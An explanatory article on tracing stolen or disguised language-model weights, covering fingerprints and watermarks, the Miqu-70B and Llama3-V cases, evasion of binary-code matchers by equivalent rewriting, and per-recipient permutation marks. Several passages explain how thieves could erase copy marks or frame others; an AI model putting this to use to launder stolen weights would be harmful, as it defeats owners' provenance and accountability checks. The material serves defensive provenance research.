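# Functionally equivalent copies and the tracing of stolen model weights

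## Stolen weights, fingerprints and functionally equivalent copies

Tracing the provenance of an AI model means finding out which earlier model, if any, its numbers came from. Training a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) can take months of expensive computing, but anyone with access to the resulting files can easily copy them. Whoever takes the files can rename them, train the model a little further or rearrange its numbers, and then publish it as original work. An examiner comparing two models has to judge whether one is a disguised copy of the other or whether two teams developed similar models independently.

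A model's weights are numbers that start at random values. Training adjusts them in small steps until the model predicts text well. The architecture, which specifies which numbers multiply which, normally stays the same throughout training. The weights and architecture together make up the trained model, and anyone who has both can run it on rented machines without asking the developer.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, describe two ways in which developers lose control of their weights. A private model can leak through a careless employee or a break-in. Alternatively, someone can re-release published weights with small changes and ignore the terms of their licence, which might demand credit or forbid commercial use. The examiner's technical problem is the same in both cases, although only a leak involves taking something secret.

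### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that handles text as a sequence of tokens. A component called the tokenizer splits the text into these tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The embedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the model represents the token by that row, a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks. An output layer then turns the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

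Each block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Attention carries information from one token to another and uses four matrices of weights. The query and key matrices each turn a token's vector into a shorter one, and the product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much the second token contributes to the first. The value matrix produces the content each token contributes. The output matrix converts the weighted sum of those contributions into a vector that the block adds to the token's own.

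The feed-forward layer works on each token separately. In the common variant that Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, write down, it computes

D(σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux)),

where x is the token's vector, σ is a simple function of a single number, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. G and U are matrices with one row per hidden unit, and D has one column per hidden unit. So a hidden unit is just a row of G, the matching row of U and the matching column of D. Normalisation layers sit between these parts. They bring each vector to a standard size and multiply every coordinate by a learned number.

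Different provenance tests use different parts of the model. One tool from the networking company Cisco combines signals from the embeddings and normalisation layers with direct comparison of weights, according to UC Today's *Cisco Debuts Model Provenance Kit to Help Enterprises Vet Third-Party AI Models*. Other tests use only the attention matrices. Still others record the model's internal activity rather than its weights. This activity consists of the vectors that flow through the blocks when the model processes a particular text, so it changes with the input, unlike the weights.

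### Fingerprints, watermarks and derived models

A fingerprint is a feature that a model already has and that an examiner can use to recognise it and the models made from it. A watermark is a signal that the developer deliberately puts into the model so that it can be recognised later. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, point out that a watermark may reduce performance and cannot protect a model that has already been released without one. Xu and colleagues use "fingerprinting" for both ideas and distinguish intrinsic from invasive kinds. The narrower sense of "fingerprint" is older and suits an examiner better, because only a watermark requires the owner to have planned ahead.

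Tang and colleagues say a fingerprint should survive when someone modifies the model (robustness) and should not appear in unrelated models, even ones with the same architecture (uniqueness). An examiner could miss a modified copy if the fingerprint isn't robust, or wrongly judge an unrelated model to be a copy, a false positive, if it isn't unique.

Access to the suspect model matters as much as the choice of feature. A white-box test requires the model's weights or internal activity, while a black-box test requires only its answers to queries, which may be all an outsider can get if the model runs behind a paid service.

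A model counts as a copy, or derived model, if somebody made it from another model's weights. They may have trained the weights further on new text (fine-tuning), removed some of the weights or layers (pruning), stored the weights with less precision (quantisation), or combined them with the weights of other models (merging). An independent model is one that its makers trained from their own random starting weights. Zhu and colleagues apply this definition strictly, counting two models with separate random starts as independent even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's output.

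That last case is distillation, which is easy to confuse with theft of weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to an existing model, the teacher, and trains a new model, the student, on the answers. The student may end up with much of the teacher's skill and some of its habits, but the developer doesn't copy the teacher's weights or need access to its files. The two models may well give similar answers, but if the student began from its own random values, their weights should show no resemblance.

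Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution, a set of definitions published in 2026, counts formal distillation as a provenance link, but not training on another model's generated text alone. Under Zhu and colleagues' definition, neither produces a derived model. Their definition is more useful to an examiner looking for stolen weights because it matches what a test on weights can detect.

A single model can also have both kinds of parent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is named after both its teacher, DeepSeek's R1, and the source of its weights, Alibaba's Qwen. NVIDIA made AceReason-Nemotron-7B by training that model further, so *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists NVIDIA's model among those with Qwen weights.

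### Miqu-70B

According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, an anonymous user uploaded a language model of unknown origin, named miqu-1-70b, to the model-sharing site Hugging Face on or about 28 January 2024, and a link to it appeared on the message board 4chan the same day. Users found that it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. The clues to its origin were weak. Its prompt format, the layout users had to follow in their requests, matched that of the French company Mistral, and one researcher publicly wondered whether "miqu" was short for "Mistral quantized".

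The repository, miqudev's *miqu-1-70b*, holds three quantised versions of the model, at 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. Within days another user converted the model back to an unquantised format, so four different sets of files were in circulation, all recognisably the same model.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak on 31 January in a post on X, which TechBriefly's *Mistral Medium leak Miqu 70B and Mistral 70B* (2024) reproduces. He wrote that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's openly released Llama 2. He did not say what the watermark encoded or whether it had led Mistral to the customer. On Hugging Face, he proposed an edit to the model's description page under the heading "Might consider attribution".

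Zhu and colleagues later used a statistical test on the weights to confirm that Miqu-70B derives from Llama 2. The evidence that the weights passed through Mistral, which is what made their release a leak, is Mensch's statement.

### Llama3-V

On 29 May 2024 a small team that included two Stanford students announced Llama3-V, a model that handled both images and text. The team claimed that $500 was enough to train a model better than OpenAI's GPT-4V, according to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024). A Hugging Face user, pzc163, soon opened a thread accusing the project of taking work from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an openly released model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. Other users found that the code and model structure were very similar, with some variables renamed. The tokenizer was also the same, including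 special symbols that the MiniCPM developers had newly defined.

ModelBest then produced better evidence. The MiniCPM developers had trained their model to read characters from the Qinghua bamboo slips, ancient Chinese texts of the Warring States period. They had spent months scanning and labelling the characters by hand and had not published the data. On 2 June the company confirmed that Llama3-V could also read the characters and made the same mistakes as MiniCPM.

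The shared mistakes are stronger evidence than the shared successes. Two models that both learned to read the slips would agree wherever they were right, but a character can be misread in many ways, and separately trained models are unlikely to make the same errors. In the vocabulary above, this is a black-box fingerprint, and an unusually good one because the training data was private. However, a student distilled from MiniCPM's answers could have picked up the same errors without copying any weights. The shared errors show that Llama3-V depended on MiniCPM somehow, and the matching code, structure and tokenizer make direct reuse the more likely explanation.

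As with Miqu-70B, the case ended with a confession, which came quickly. Peng's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project* quotes the authors' admission that the architecture was "very similar". The two students apologised on 3 June and withdrew the model. Yicai Global's *Stanford AI team says sorry for plagiarizing LLM code* adds that they had asked the third member, who wrote the code, for proof of originality and the training code, but had received no reply.

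### Cisco's lineage study

Companies that download models have a more routine reason to care about ancestry. Cisco argues that if an upstream model turns out to contain a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), its users need to know which downstream models to check, and they can't learn this from a list of publishers' names. In April 2026 Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, an open-source program that compares two transformers' architecture data, tokenizers and weights. In August, Chang and colleagues at Cisco and a firm named VAIL published a test of whether a model's ancestry can still be detected after a second company has retrained and renamed it.

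The researchers chose NVIDIA's Nemotron family because NVIDIA has documented which of the models started from Alibaba's Qwen weights, which from Meta's Llama weights and which from its own. For each Nemotron model, they listed the nearest neighbours in a catalogue of public models and counted what share were Qwen models. They used Cisco's score, which averages five signals from the weights, to find the 15 nearest of 184 models. They also used VAIL's method, which works from the raw output scores a model produces on fixed inputs, to find the 100 nearest of 1,159.

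| Origin of the Nemotron model's weights | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco (weights) | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL (behaviour) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (22 models) | 28.1% (27 models) |
| NVIDIA | 11.9% (9 models) | 20.4% (10 models) |
| Llama | 0.0% (6 models) | 3.9% (9 models) |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods reproduce the documented order. When the researchers randomly shuffled the shares among the three groups 100,000 times, an ordering at least as strong appeared once for VAIL and never for Cisco.

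In the middle row, the models that NVIDIA trained from its own starting point have no more Qwen neighbours than the catalogue average when compared by weights, but they have more when compared by behaviour. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training text, so the difference could come from training that made the models' answers more like Qwen's without making their weights more similar. Chang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, but they cannot rule out differences between the catalogues or sampling noise.

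These are averages over groups, but an examiner usually has one suspect model. Under Cisco's score, individual models with Qwen weights had Qwen shares between 7% and 33%, and so did individual models with NVIDIA's own weights, so a share of 20% in a single model would not show whose weights it had. The share of neighbours is less precise than a direct comparison of two models, so these results don't show how well the kit itself works. Under Cisco's own rules, statistical similarity alone does not establish a link. That requires official documentation that names the parent, verification of the saved weights, or an authoritative analysis by a third party. A thief will not supply the documentation, so the examiner has to rely on technical analysis.

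### A network with two hidden units

NVIDIA published where its weights came from, so the Nemotron study did not test a case where someone was hiding the weights' origin. Hiding it is possible because different weights can compute exactly the same function, as a very small network can illustrate.

Take a network that receives one number, x, and has two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by an input weight and passes the result on only if it is positive; otherwise it passes zero. The network multiplies what each unit passes by an output weight and adds the two results. With input weights (2, −1) and output weights (3, 5), the output is

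f(x) = 3·max(0, 2x) + 5·max(0, −x).

At x = 1, only the unit with input weight 2 is active, so the output is 3 × 2 = 6. At x = −1, only the other unit is active, so the output is 5 × 1 = 5.

Listing the two units in the opposite order changes the input weights to (−1, 2) and the output weights to (5, 3). The sum has the same two terms as before, so the output is still 6 at x = 1 and 5 at x = −1, and it is unchanged for every other x. The new network is a functionally equivalent copy, which means its contents differ from the original's but its output is the same for every input. Computer programs can also be rewritten without changing their output.

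Simple comparisons fail on this copy, even though the network behaves exactly as before. A file hash, a short code computed from every byte of a file, is different because any change to the file alters it. Cosine similarity does little better. It multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by both lists' vector lengths, so identical lists score 1. For (2, −1, 3, 5) and (−1, 2, 5, 3), the sum is 26 and the divisor is 39, which gives 0.67.

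Multiplying each unit's input weight by its output weight also gives the same unordered set of products for the original and the copy. The products are 2 × 3 = 6 and −1 × 5 = −5 in the original, and −5 and 6 in the copy. This set is an invariant, a quantity that stays the same under a family of equivalent rewritings. It also stays the same if someone doubles a unit's input weight and halves its output weight.

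Rewriting the weights defeats the obvious comparisons but leaves others intact. The examiner has to find a quantity that the rewriting cannot change, then show that a match means copying. In the toy network, a match does not mean that. The numbers 6 and −5 are the slopes of the function to the right and left of zero, so any two-unit network of this form that computes the same function must have them, including one that a stranger trained from scratch. A language model has billions of weights, and training runs from different random starts can reach similar behaviour with quite different values, which makes it possible to tell a copy from an independently trained model that behaves similarly.

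The same swap works in full-sized models. Zhu and colleagues show that reordering the rows of G and U in a feed-forward layer, and the columns of D to match, does not change the layer's output, though on a real machine the last digits may shift because computers round when they add. Ten hidden units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and real layers have thousands of units.

Further training makes the comparison harder because it changes the function as well as the weights. If it moved the input weight 2 to 2.1 and the output weight 5 to 4.9, the products would become 6.3 and −4.9, close to the original pair but no longer equal to it. The examiner would then have to decide how close the products must be to count as a match.

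## What randomised rewriting does to program matching

A programmer can completely rewrite a program without changing its output, as with the two-unit network. Security researchers have spent more than thirty years generating such copies automatically, and others have built tools to recognise them. Their results give an examiner a good idea of which comparisons still work on a disguised copy, although weights differ from programs in several ways that matter here.

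### Origins of software diversification

Software diversification is the automatic, randomised generation of functionally equivalent versions of a program. Frederick Cohen proposed it in 1993 as a defence for operating systems, in *Operating System Protection Through Program Evolution*. He counted two programs as equivalent if the same sequence of inputs always produced the same sequence of outputs. Equivalent versions could differ in speed and in how much space they took up. An attacker who had learned to break one version might fail against another.

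Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997), in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, argued for the same idea with an analogy from biology. A species with little genetic variety is vulnerable to a single disease. Similarly, thousands or even millions of computers were running almost the same software, so a script that broke into one would probably work on the rest. Much of this uniformity served no purpose. Programming languages leave many details open, such as where in memory a program keeps a variable, and compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, usually settle those details the same way every time. Forrest and colleagues proposed settling them at random.

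Forrest and colleagues tested the idea on a known attack against lpr, a Linux printing program. The attack gave lpr more text than it had set aside space for, and the excess overwrote the address of the next instructions to run. The attacker had to know the exact distance from that space to the address. The researchers altered a compiler to add a random number of bytes, between 8 and 64, to the larger blocks of a program's working memory, and the attack failed. Running times for two test programs hardly changed, although programs needed roughly 10–15% more of this kind of memory. The flaw in lpr remained, but an attacker would have had to adapt the attack to each machine.

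### What a diversifying compiler changes

*SoK*, a 2014 survey by Larsen, Homescu and colleagues, compares thirty studies of software diversity and describes diversification as a close relative of ordinary compiler optimisation. An optimising compiler checks whether a change to the code is safe, estimates whether it would help, and then makes it. A diversifying compiler replaces or supplements the estimate with a random draw, so a different seed (the number that starts the sequence of draws) produces a different program.

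Some of the changes replace instructions with equivalent ones. For example, instead of adding a number, a processor can negate it and subtract the result. The changes can also reassign registers, the small storage slots that hold the values the processor is working on, because it rarely matters which register holds which value.

Other changes rearrange the code. A compiler can swap two instructions if neither depends on the other's result. It can reorder basic blocks, which are runs of instructions that always execute from first to last, as long as it adds jumps to connect them. It can also put functions (the named routines that make up a program) in any order, split one function into two, or copy the body of one into another.

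Memory layout can also vary, as with Forrest and colleagues' padding. Operating systems commonly load programs at a random address, which Larsen and colleagues considered the only randomised defence in wide use in 2014. A compiler can also insert any number of instructions that have no effect, so a program has infinitely many equivalent versions.

Program matching first appears in this work as an attacker's tool. When a company releases a security fix, attackers compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then target users who haven't updated. If the company randomises every release, the real change is hard to find among the artificial ones. With stolen weights, the roles are reversed, as the examiner does the matching and the thief benefits from the rewriting.

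Larsen and colleagues also describe a way to trace pirated software. A company could give each customer a version generated from a different seed and record who bought which. If a pirated copy turned up, the company could identify the buyer from its contents. The seed works as a copy mark, a watermark that differs for each recipient.

How much diversification slows a program depends on the method. The slowdown was generally 1% to 11% when the software company rewrote the program before distributing it, and typically 1% to 250% when the rewriting took place on the user's machine. Of the two methods that specifically targeted matching tools, one slowed programs by 5–10%, and the other slowed them by 5–30% and made the code 15–20% larger. Larsen and colleagues took these figures from papers by the methods' own developers, who used different benchmarks, so small differences between methods don't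 mean much.

### From bytes to structure and behaviour

A matching tool tries to decide whether two pieces of compiled code came from the same source code. Comparing their bytes often fails even without deliberate disguise, because the same source code produces different bytes when compiled for a different processor or at a different optimisation setting. Deliberate rewriting makes matching harder. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) describes how virus writers use programs that constantly change their own form so that antivirus software will not recognise them.

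Developers of matching tools therefore turned to features that are harder to change. Google's BinDiff counts a function's basic blocks, the jumps between them and the calls to other functions. It also compares control-flow graphs, which show where each block can lead. More recent tools use neural networks to turn each function into a vector, and functions that do the same work should get similar vectors. Some of these networks learn from the instructions, some from the control-flow graph, and some from the paths the program could take when it runs.

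In *Fool Me If You Can*, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how well six such matchers work on rewritten programs. They started from 620 compiled programs, including standard Linux utilities and the web server nginx, and used eight kinds of equivalent rewriting to make 9,565 variants. For each matcher they reported recall, the share of truly matching functions that it recognised, before and after the rewriting. The table gives the results for two of the milder kinds. One replaces and rearranges instructions within a block without changing the program's length, and the other only changes the order of the blocks.

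| Matcher | What it mainly uses | Recall before and after equal-length rewriting | Recall before and after block reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genius | Control-flow graph | 94.3% → 56.4% | 95.2% → 90.7% |
| Gemini | Control-flow graph | 88.6% → 55.4% | 90.5% → 85.7% |
| Asm2Vec | Instructions along possible paths | 81.9% → 73.3% | 69.8% → 68.7% |
| SAFE | Instructions | 78.2% → 50.9% | 76.2% → 69.5% |
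| Trex | Instructions and approximate execution traces | 90.5% → 83.1% | 89.7% → 86.1% |
| BinShot | Instructions | 95.3% → 27.1% | 97.2% → 3.6% |

BinShot had the highest recall of the six on the original programs, but it missed nearly everything once the blocks were reordered. It has no information about the control-flow graph. Genius and Gemini do, and they lost only about five percentage points because reordering leaves that graph largely intact. They lost more than 30 under the equal-length rewriting, perhaps because they also record details of the instructions inside each block.

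The ranking changed when Uhm and colleagues disrupted the control-flow graph itself by sending every block through one central switch. Recall fell from 95.2% to 27.9% for Genius and from 90.5% to 29.4% for Gemini, while BinShot did comparatively well. Each matcher did badly when the rewriting changed the feature it depended on. An examiner would therefore learn little from a single failed match without knowing what the suspect might have changed.

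Asm2Vec and Trex, which take account of how a program might run, were the steadiest under the two treatments in the table, probably because an equivalent program still has to carry out the same computation even when its instructions look different. Asm2Vec still lost 19 percentage points when the blocks went through a central switch, and 40 when Uhm and colleagues combined that treatment with two others.

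Rewriting can also create false matches. Uhm and colleagues padded one function with instructions that never run so that BinShot would match it to an unrelated one. With at most 20 added instructions they succeeded in 61% to 98% of attempts, depending on the function they were imitating, and with at most 100 they succeeded in nearly 99% or more. Someone could exploit this weakness to frame an innocent developer, so high recall alone would not make a matcher reliable.

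*Khaos* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested a more radical kind of rewriting, which moves code between functions. Most matchers compare functions one at a time, and a function rewritten this way may have no single counterpart. The researchers ran five matchers on standard benchmark programs and 108 Linux utilities, and counted how often the top-ranked candidate was correct, leniently accepting a match with any fragment of the original function. The headline result is that accuracy fell below 19% while programs ran less than 7% slower on average. But BinDiff did much better than the other four matchers because it uses function names, which the test files still contained. Software companies usually remove these names before distributing a program, so the other four tools' results are more relevant to a real investigation.

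In a second test, the researchers looked for fourteen functions with known security flaws. After the strongest rewriting, Asm2Vec failed to rank the correct function among its top 50 candidates in more than 80% of cases. An analyst checking the candidates by hand would probably have stopped by the fiftieth.

These evasions slowed programs little. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues report at least a tenfold slowdown from a stronger disguise, which translates a program into a private instruction set and interprets it as it runs. The equal-length rewriting in Uhm and colleagues' study adds no bytes, and Larsen and colleagues list no slowdown for the original version of the method, although they call its benchmark unorthodox. Producing the rewritten programs did take a lot of computing. Uhm and colleagues needed about 624 hours to make 597 variants, and another 23 programs exceeded their two-hour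 limit.

Both studies tested the matchers without modifying them. Uhm and colleagues suggest that training on rewritten programs could make a matcher more robust, but they did not test this.

### Obfuscation and exact watermarks

A better matcher might catch copies that today's tools miss, so experiments alone can't show that a disguise will always work. Cryptographers have instead asked what an ideal disguise would make impossible to detect.

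Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that people who have the code cannot work out how it does its job. In its most ambitious form, they would learn nothing from the code that they couldn't learn by running it. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that this form cannot work for every program.

This result does not rule out a weaker form, indistinguishability obfuscation. Suppose two programs have the same length and give the same output for every input. The obfuscator takes one of them and randomly produces an equivalent program. It is secure if no feasible computation can identify which of the two it took with noticeably more success than guessing.

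According to the history in *On Quantum Obfuscation* (2016), Goldwasser and Rothblum later proved that no obfuscator can offer the same guarantee against unlimited computing power, unless a standard conjecture about computational complexity is false. Garg and colleagues proposed the first convincing candidate for the version that assumes limited computing power in 2013. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020) then gave a construction that is secure if more established conjectures hold, but it is far too slow to use on a program as large as a language model.

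Barak and colleagues had already observed that indistinguishability obfuscation, if it exists, would remove any watermark that preserves a program's function exactly.

1. An owner has an unmarked program, P, and a marked version, M, which gives the same output as P for every input. The owner also has a detector, a procedure that runs in feasible time and reports whether a program carries the mark.
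2. A thief who has M runs it through the obfuscator. The result, O(M), still gives the same output for every input.
3. Imagine that somebody had put P through the same obfuscator and obtained O(P). P and M compute the same function, and adding instructions that do nothing can make them equally long. No feasible procedure can therefore tell O(M) from O(P).
4. The detector is a feasible procedure. If it found the mark in O(M) 99% of the time, it would have to find it in O(P) almost 99% of the time as well.
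5. O(P) comes from a program that nobody marked, so those detections would be false positives. A detector that avoids such false positives must also miss O(M).

The thief does not need to know what the mark is or where the owner put it. The thief does not need P either, since O(P) appears only in the reasoning.

The same reasoning applies to the purchase records that Larsen and colleagues describe. Two customers' versions have different contents but compute the same function, so after obfuscation no feasible test could reveal which customer's version the thief had started from. A company could use such versions to trace a leaker only if the leaker had no good obfuscator.

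The argument does not cover marks that change the program's behaviour, even slightly. If M gives a different output from P for even one input, the two no longer compute the same function and step 3 fails. *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities* (2016), by Aloni Cohen and colleagues, constructs marks of this kind for certain cryptographic functions, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation exists. The marked program may be wrong on a fraction of inputs so small that no user would notice. An attacker cannot feasibly produce an unmarked program that computes the function correctly on even a small share of inputs.

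That guarantee does not extend to language models. It depends on functions whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, so an attacker can't reconstruct them from examples, whereas distillation reconstructs a good part of a language model from its answers. Researchers therefore have to test experimentally whether a slightly altered model keeps its mark.

The argument also does not rule out recognising the function itself. In step 5, a detection in O(P) is a mistake only if the owner was looking for the mark. An owner who wants to know whether a program computes their function can run it on chosen inputs, and exact obfuscation cannot change the answers. The MiniCPM developers did something similar when they asked Llama3-V to read the bamboo slips. The misreadings were part of the model's behaviour, so an exact rewriting would have preserved them. However, every exact copy of a model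 makes the same mistakes, so this kind of evidence cannot identify which recipient leaked the model.

### Programs compared with weights

The argument against exact watermarks relies on a thief being able to turn a program into any other program with the same output. Experiments suggest that ordinary software can be varied in many ways even without such an obfuscator. In *Tailored Source Code Transformations to Synthesize Computationally Diverse Program Variants*, Baudry, Allier and Monperrus (2013) added, deleted or replaced single statements in nine open-source programs and collected 30,184 versions that passed the original program's tests. In the three programs they examined more closely, over 40% of the versions made different calls or handled different data as they ran. Passing the same tests doesn't prove that two programs agree on every input, so some of these versions may not be functionally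 equivalent, but a thief only needs one that works.

A thief has less freedom to rewrite network weights than to rewrite a program. To run the copy with standard software on standard hardware, the thief has to keep the same architecture, with matrices of the same shapes in the same places, and so can't split a matrix the way a compiler splits a function. The thief can only make changes that cancel out, such as reordering and rescaling the hidden units in the toy network.

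These changes still allow an enormous number of copies, but the number of kinds of change matters more to an examiner. With an invariant such as the toy network's products, the examiner doesn't have to try every ordering. Nobody can do the same for programs in general, because a new way of restructuring the code may change whatever feature the matcher relies on. This advantage with weights depends on having a reasonably complete list of exact rewritings, and researchers may not have found them all.

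A thief could escape the restriction by changing the architecture or by turning the model into an obfuscated program. In theory, obfuscation would remove any exact mark. But others could no longer load and fine-tune the result as ordinary weights, and today's theoretical obfuscators would make it too slow to run. The theorem therefore poses little practical threat to recognising stolen weights.

Exact copy marks can fail without any advanced obfuscation. A small-scale version of the argument against exact watermarks shows why. If a developer gave each recipient a copy that differed only in the order of its hidden units, anyone could shuffle those units at random. Every order would then be equally likely whichever copy they started with, so even unlimited computing power could not reveal the recipient, although the products of the weights would still identify the model.

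Equivalence is also stronger evidence of copying for weights than for programs. Baudry and Monperrus describe N-version programming, in which separate teams write functionally equivalent programs from the same specification so that one team's errors are less likely to affect the others. Two correct programs for sorting a list may therefore have exactly the same outputs even if neither team has seen the other's code. But independently trained language models learn an approximate solution from text, and no specification fixes their scores for every possible next token. If two models produced identical scores on many varied inputs, copying would be by far the most likely explanation.

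A thief can easily avoid an exact match, however, because a network still works after small changes throughout. Uhm and colleagues point out that a single wrong bit in a program's instructions can make it fail. But fine-tuning can slightly adjust every weight in a language model and leave it working as well as before, or better. To recognise such a model, the examiner needs a quantity that equivalent rewriting doesn't change and that further training changes much less than a new random start would.

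## Deciding what to identify: the model or the individual copy

A quantity that survives equivalent rewriting can show that a suspect model came from the owner's weights, but not which recipient leaked them, because every recipient's copy gives the same value. To tell the copies apart, the owner can use equivalent rewriting to mark each one differently. A recipient can erase the mark by rewriting the copy again, but neither rewrite hides whose model it is.

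### Tracing a leak to one copy

Some leaked models have an obvious owner. Meta released its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but it appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026, *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*). Proving ownership shows that somebody broke the licence, but Liu and colleagues point out that it doesn't identify who did, so the owner has nobody to hold accountable.

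A fingerprint can't identify who received a particular copy, because it is the same in every copy. *Robust and Efficient Watermarking of Large Language Models Using Error Correction Codes* (Luan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends using fingerprints and watermarks together. To identify the recipient, the owner has to add a copy mark before handing over the weights.

Hollywood studios have for years traced leaked films to the particular copy they distributed, as *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) describes. Marks in cinema screenings can also reveal the theatre, seat and time of an illegal recording.

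A copy mark identifies the copy that was stolen, but it may not identify the culprit. An intruder could have stolen the files from an innocent recipient. In the Miqu case, Mensch blamed an employee of a customer, and a mark assigned to the customer could not have shown which employee was responsible. If a thief takes the unmarked original from the developer's machines, the stolen files have no copy mark.

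### How equivalent copies can name their recipients

*Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) uses equivalent rewriting as the mark. The owner keeps the original model and gives each recipient a differently rewritten version. All the versions give the same output apart from small rounding differences, so recipients can't notice the mark by using the model.

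The researchers used three kinds of rewriting. The first reorders the hidden units in the feed-forward layers and the heads in the attention layers (heads are smaller attention computations that run side by side). The second rescales the learned numbers in the normalisation layers and adjusts the neighbouring matrices to compensate. The third changes the query and key matrices in ways that cancel when the model multiplies a query by a key.

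To store an identifier, the owner draws up a numbered list of possible rewritings for each place in the model. Suppose the list for one feed-forward layer contains 16 orders of its hidden units. Giving a recipient order number 11 stores the number 11 there. Since 16 is 2⁴, each such choice stores four bits. The paper's example makes two choices in each of 32 blocks, one for attention and one for the feed-forward layer:

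2 × 32 × 4 = 256 bits.

That allows 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, different identifiers.

To read the mark, the owner needs both the suspect's weights and the original weights. At each place, the owner applies each of the 16 rewritings separately to the original matrix and adds up the squared differences between the result and the suspect's matrix. The rewriting with the smallest total gives the stored number.

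The network with two hidden units shows why this can work even after further training. Its original weights, (2, −1, 3, 5), stand for 0, and the swapped version, (−1, 2, 5, 3), stands for 1. If a recipient trains the swapped version until its weights are (−0.9, 2.1, 5.1, 2.8), the squared differences between the new weights and the original ones add up to 27.27. The squared differences from the swapped version add up to 0.07, so the owner still reads a 1.

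Fernandez and colleagues' experiments used 256 alternatives for each choice, so each choice stored one byte (eight bits). In a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, reordering and rescaling stored 64 bytes each, and the query-key changes stored 32. The researchers then modified the marked models and measured how many bytes they could still read correctly. The first figure in each cell comes from a fast reading that uses only 100 rows of each matrix. The figure in brackets, where there is one, comes from a full reading, which takes about 20 minutes.

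| Kind of rewriting | Random noise | 3-bit quantisation | 50% pruning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 51.4% (99.6%) | 72.0% (100%) | 100% | 100% |
| Query-key changes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rescaling | 100% | 98.1% (100%) | 100% | 100% |
| All three | 60.8% (99.8%) | 70.0% (99.4%) | 100% | 100% |

Most of the errors came from the shortcut. The fine-tuning column is the weakest evidence because it comes from a single model, while the other columns are averages over 100 marked models. The researchers also don't report whether the models were still usable after the noise or the 3-bit quantisation.

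Even a half-readable mark is enough to identify a recipient. A random byte has a 1 in 256 chance of matching, so the probability that at least 8 of 64 bytes match a given identifier by chance is about 2 in 10 billion. An owner with no particular suspect has to check every recipient's identifier, which makes a chance match more likely. With 100 recipients, the probability rises to about 2 in 100 million, in line with the 10⁻⁸ that Fernandez and colleagues quote. The probability that half the 64 bytes match by chance is below 10⁻⁶⁰. These probabilities don't apply to somebody who deliberately alters a mark.

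### Erasing the mark

Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that, as with other exact copy marks, a recipient who knows the method can erase the identifier by rewriting the copy again, without degrading the model. Combining several kinds of rewriting protects the mark only from a recipient who doesn't know them all.

They add that the owner could still recognise the model as an unauthorised copy without knowing who leaked it. They did not test this, but invariants make it possible, and lineage tests on weights rely on those invariants.

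Such a mark is still useful against careless leakers. Miqu's uploader published only quantised files, the smallest at about three bits per weight. The marks that Fernandez and colleagues tested were still readable after quantisation that coarse.

Yan and colleagues showed in 2023 that earlier white-box watermarks failed when a model's weights were rewritten without changing its function. Two 2025 papers tried to design marks for individual copies that would better withstand such rewriting.

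### Adding redundancy to the mark

Luan and colleagues kept reordering as the way to store the mark and added an error-correcting code. The code spreads an identifier over many places, so the owner can recover it even if some of them are damaged. Their smallest model, Llama 3.2-1B, has 33 places to store a symbol. The code turns one identifier, chosen from about 16.8 million, into 33 symbols. Let E be the number of wrong symbols that the owner mistakes for good ones, and S the number that the owner knows are damaged. The owner can recover the identifier as long as

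2E + S ≤ 32.

Damage therefore does half as much harm when the owner can locate it. The owner nearly always can, because the scheme uses only a tiny share of the possible orders, so a random reordering is very unlikely to produce one that it uses.

Luan and colleagues randomly reordered 32 of the 33 places in two million trials and recovered the right identifier every time. In another two million trials, they reordered all 33 and never recovered an identifier. The code doesn't solve the original problem, since a determined recipient can still erase the whole mark without changing what the model does.

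Framing an innocent recipient is harder when recipients' identifiers differ in many places. In Fernandez and colleagues' scheme, an owner who numbers recipients in sequence may give two of them identifiers that differ in only one place, and a change there could turn one recipient's mark into the other's. In Luan and colleagues' scheme, none of two million complete reorderings of the mark produced another valid identifier.

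Ordinary modifications hardly affected the mark. The researchers tried 2-bit quantisation, 70% pruning and fine-tuning on up to 100 million tokens, and found at most one damaged place in any of six models. The longest fine-tuning ruined the models but left the marks almost intact. Llama 3.1-8B's score on HellaSwag, a four-option multiple-choice test, fell from 66% to 26%, about what guessing would give.

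All this assumes that the owner has the original and the recipients don't. Recipients may know how the scheme works, but not the owner's secret settings.

### Tying the mark to an invariant

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) objected in *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* that a recipient could easily erase identity information from Fernandez and colleagues' copies. Their own mark changes the values of some weights instead of just their arrangement.

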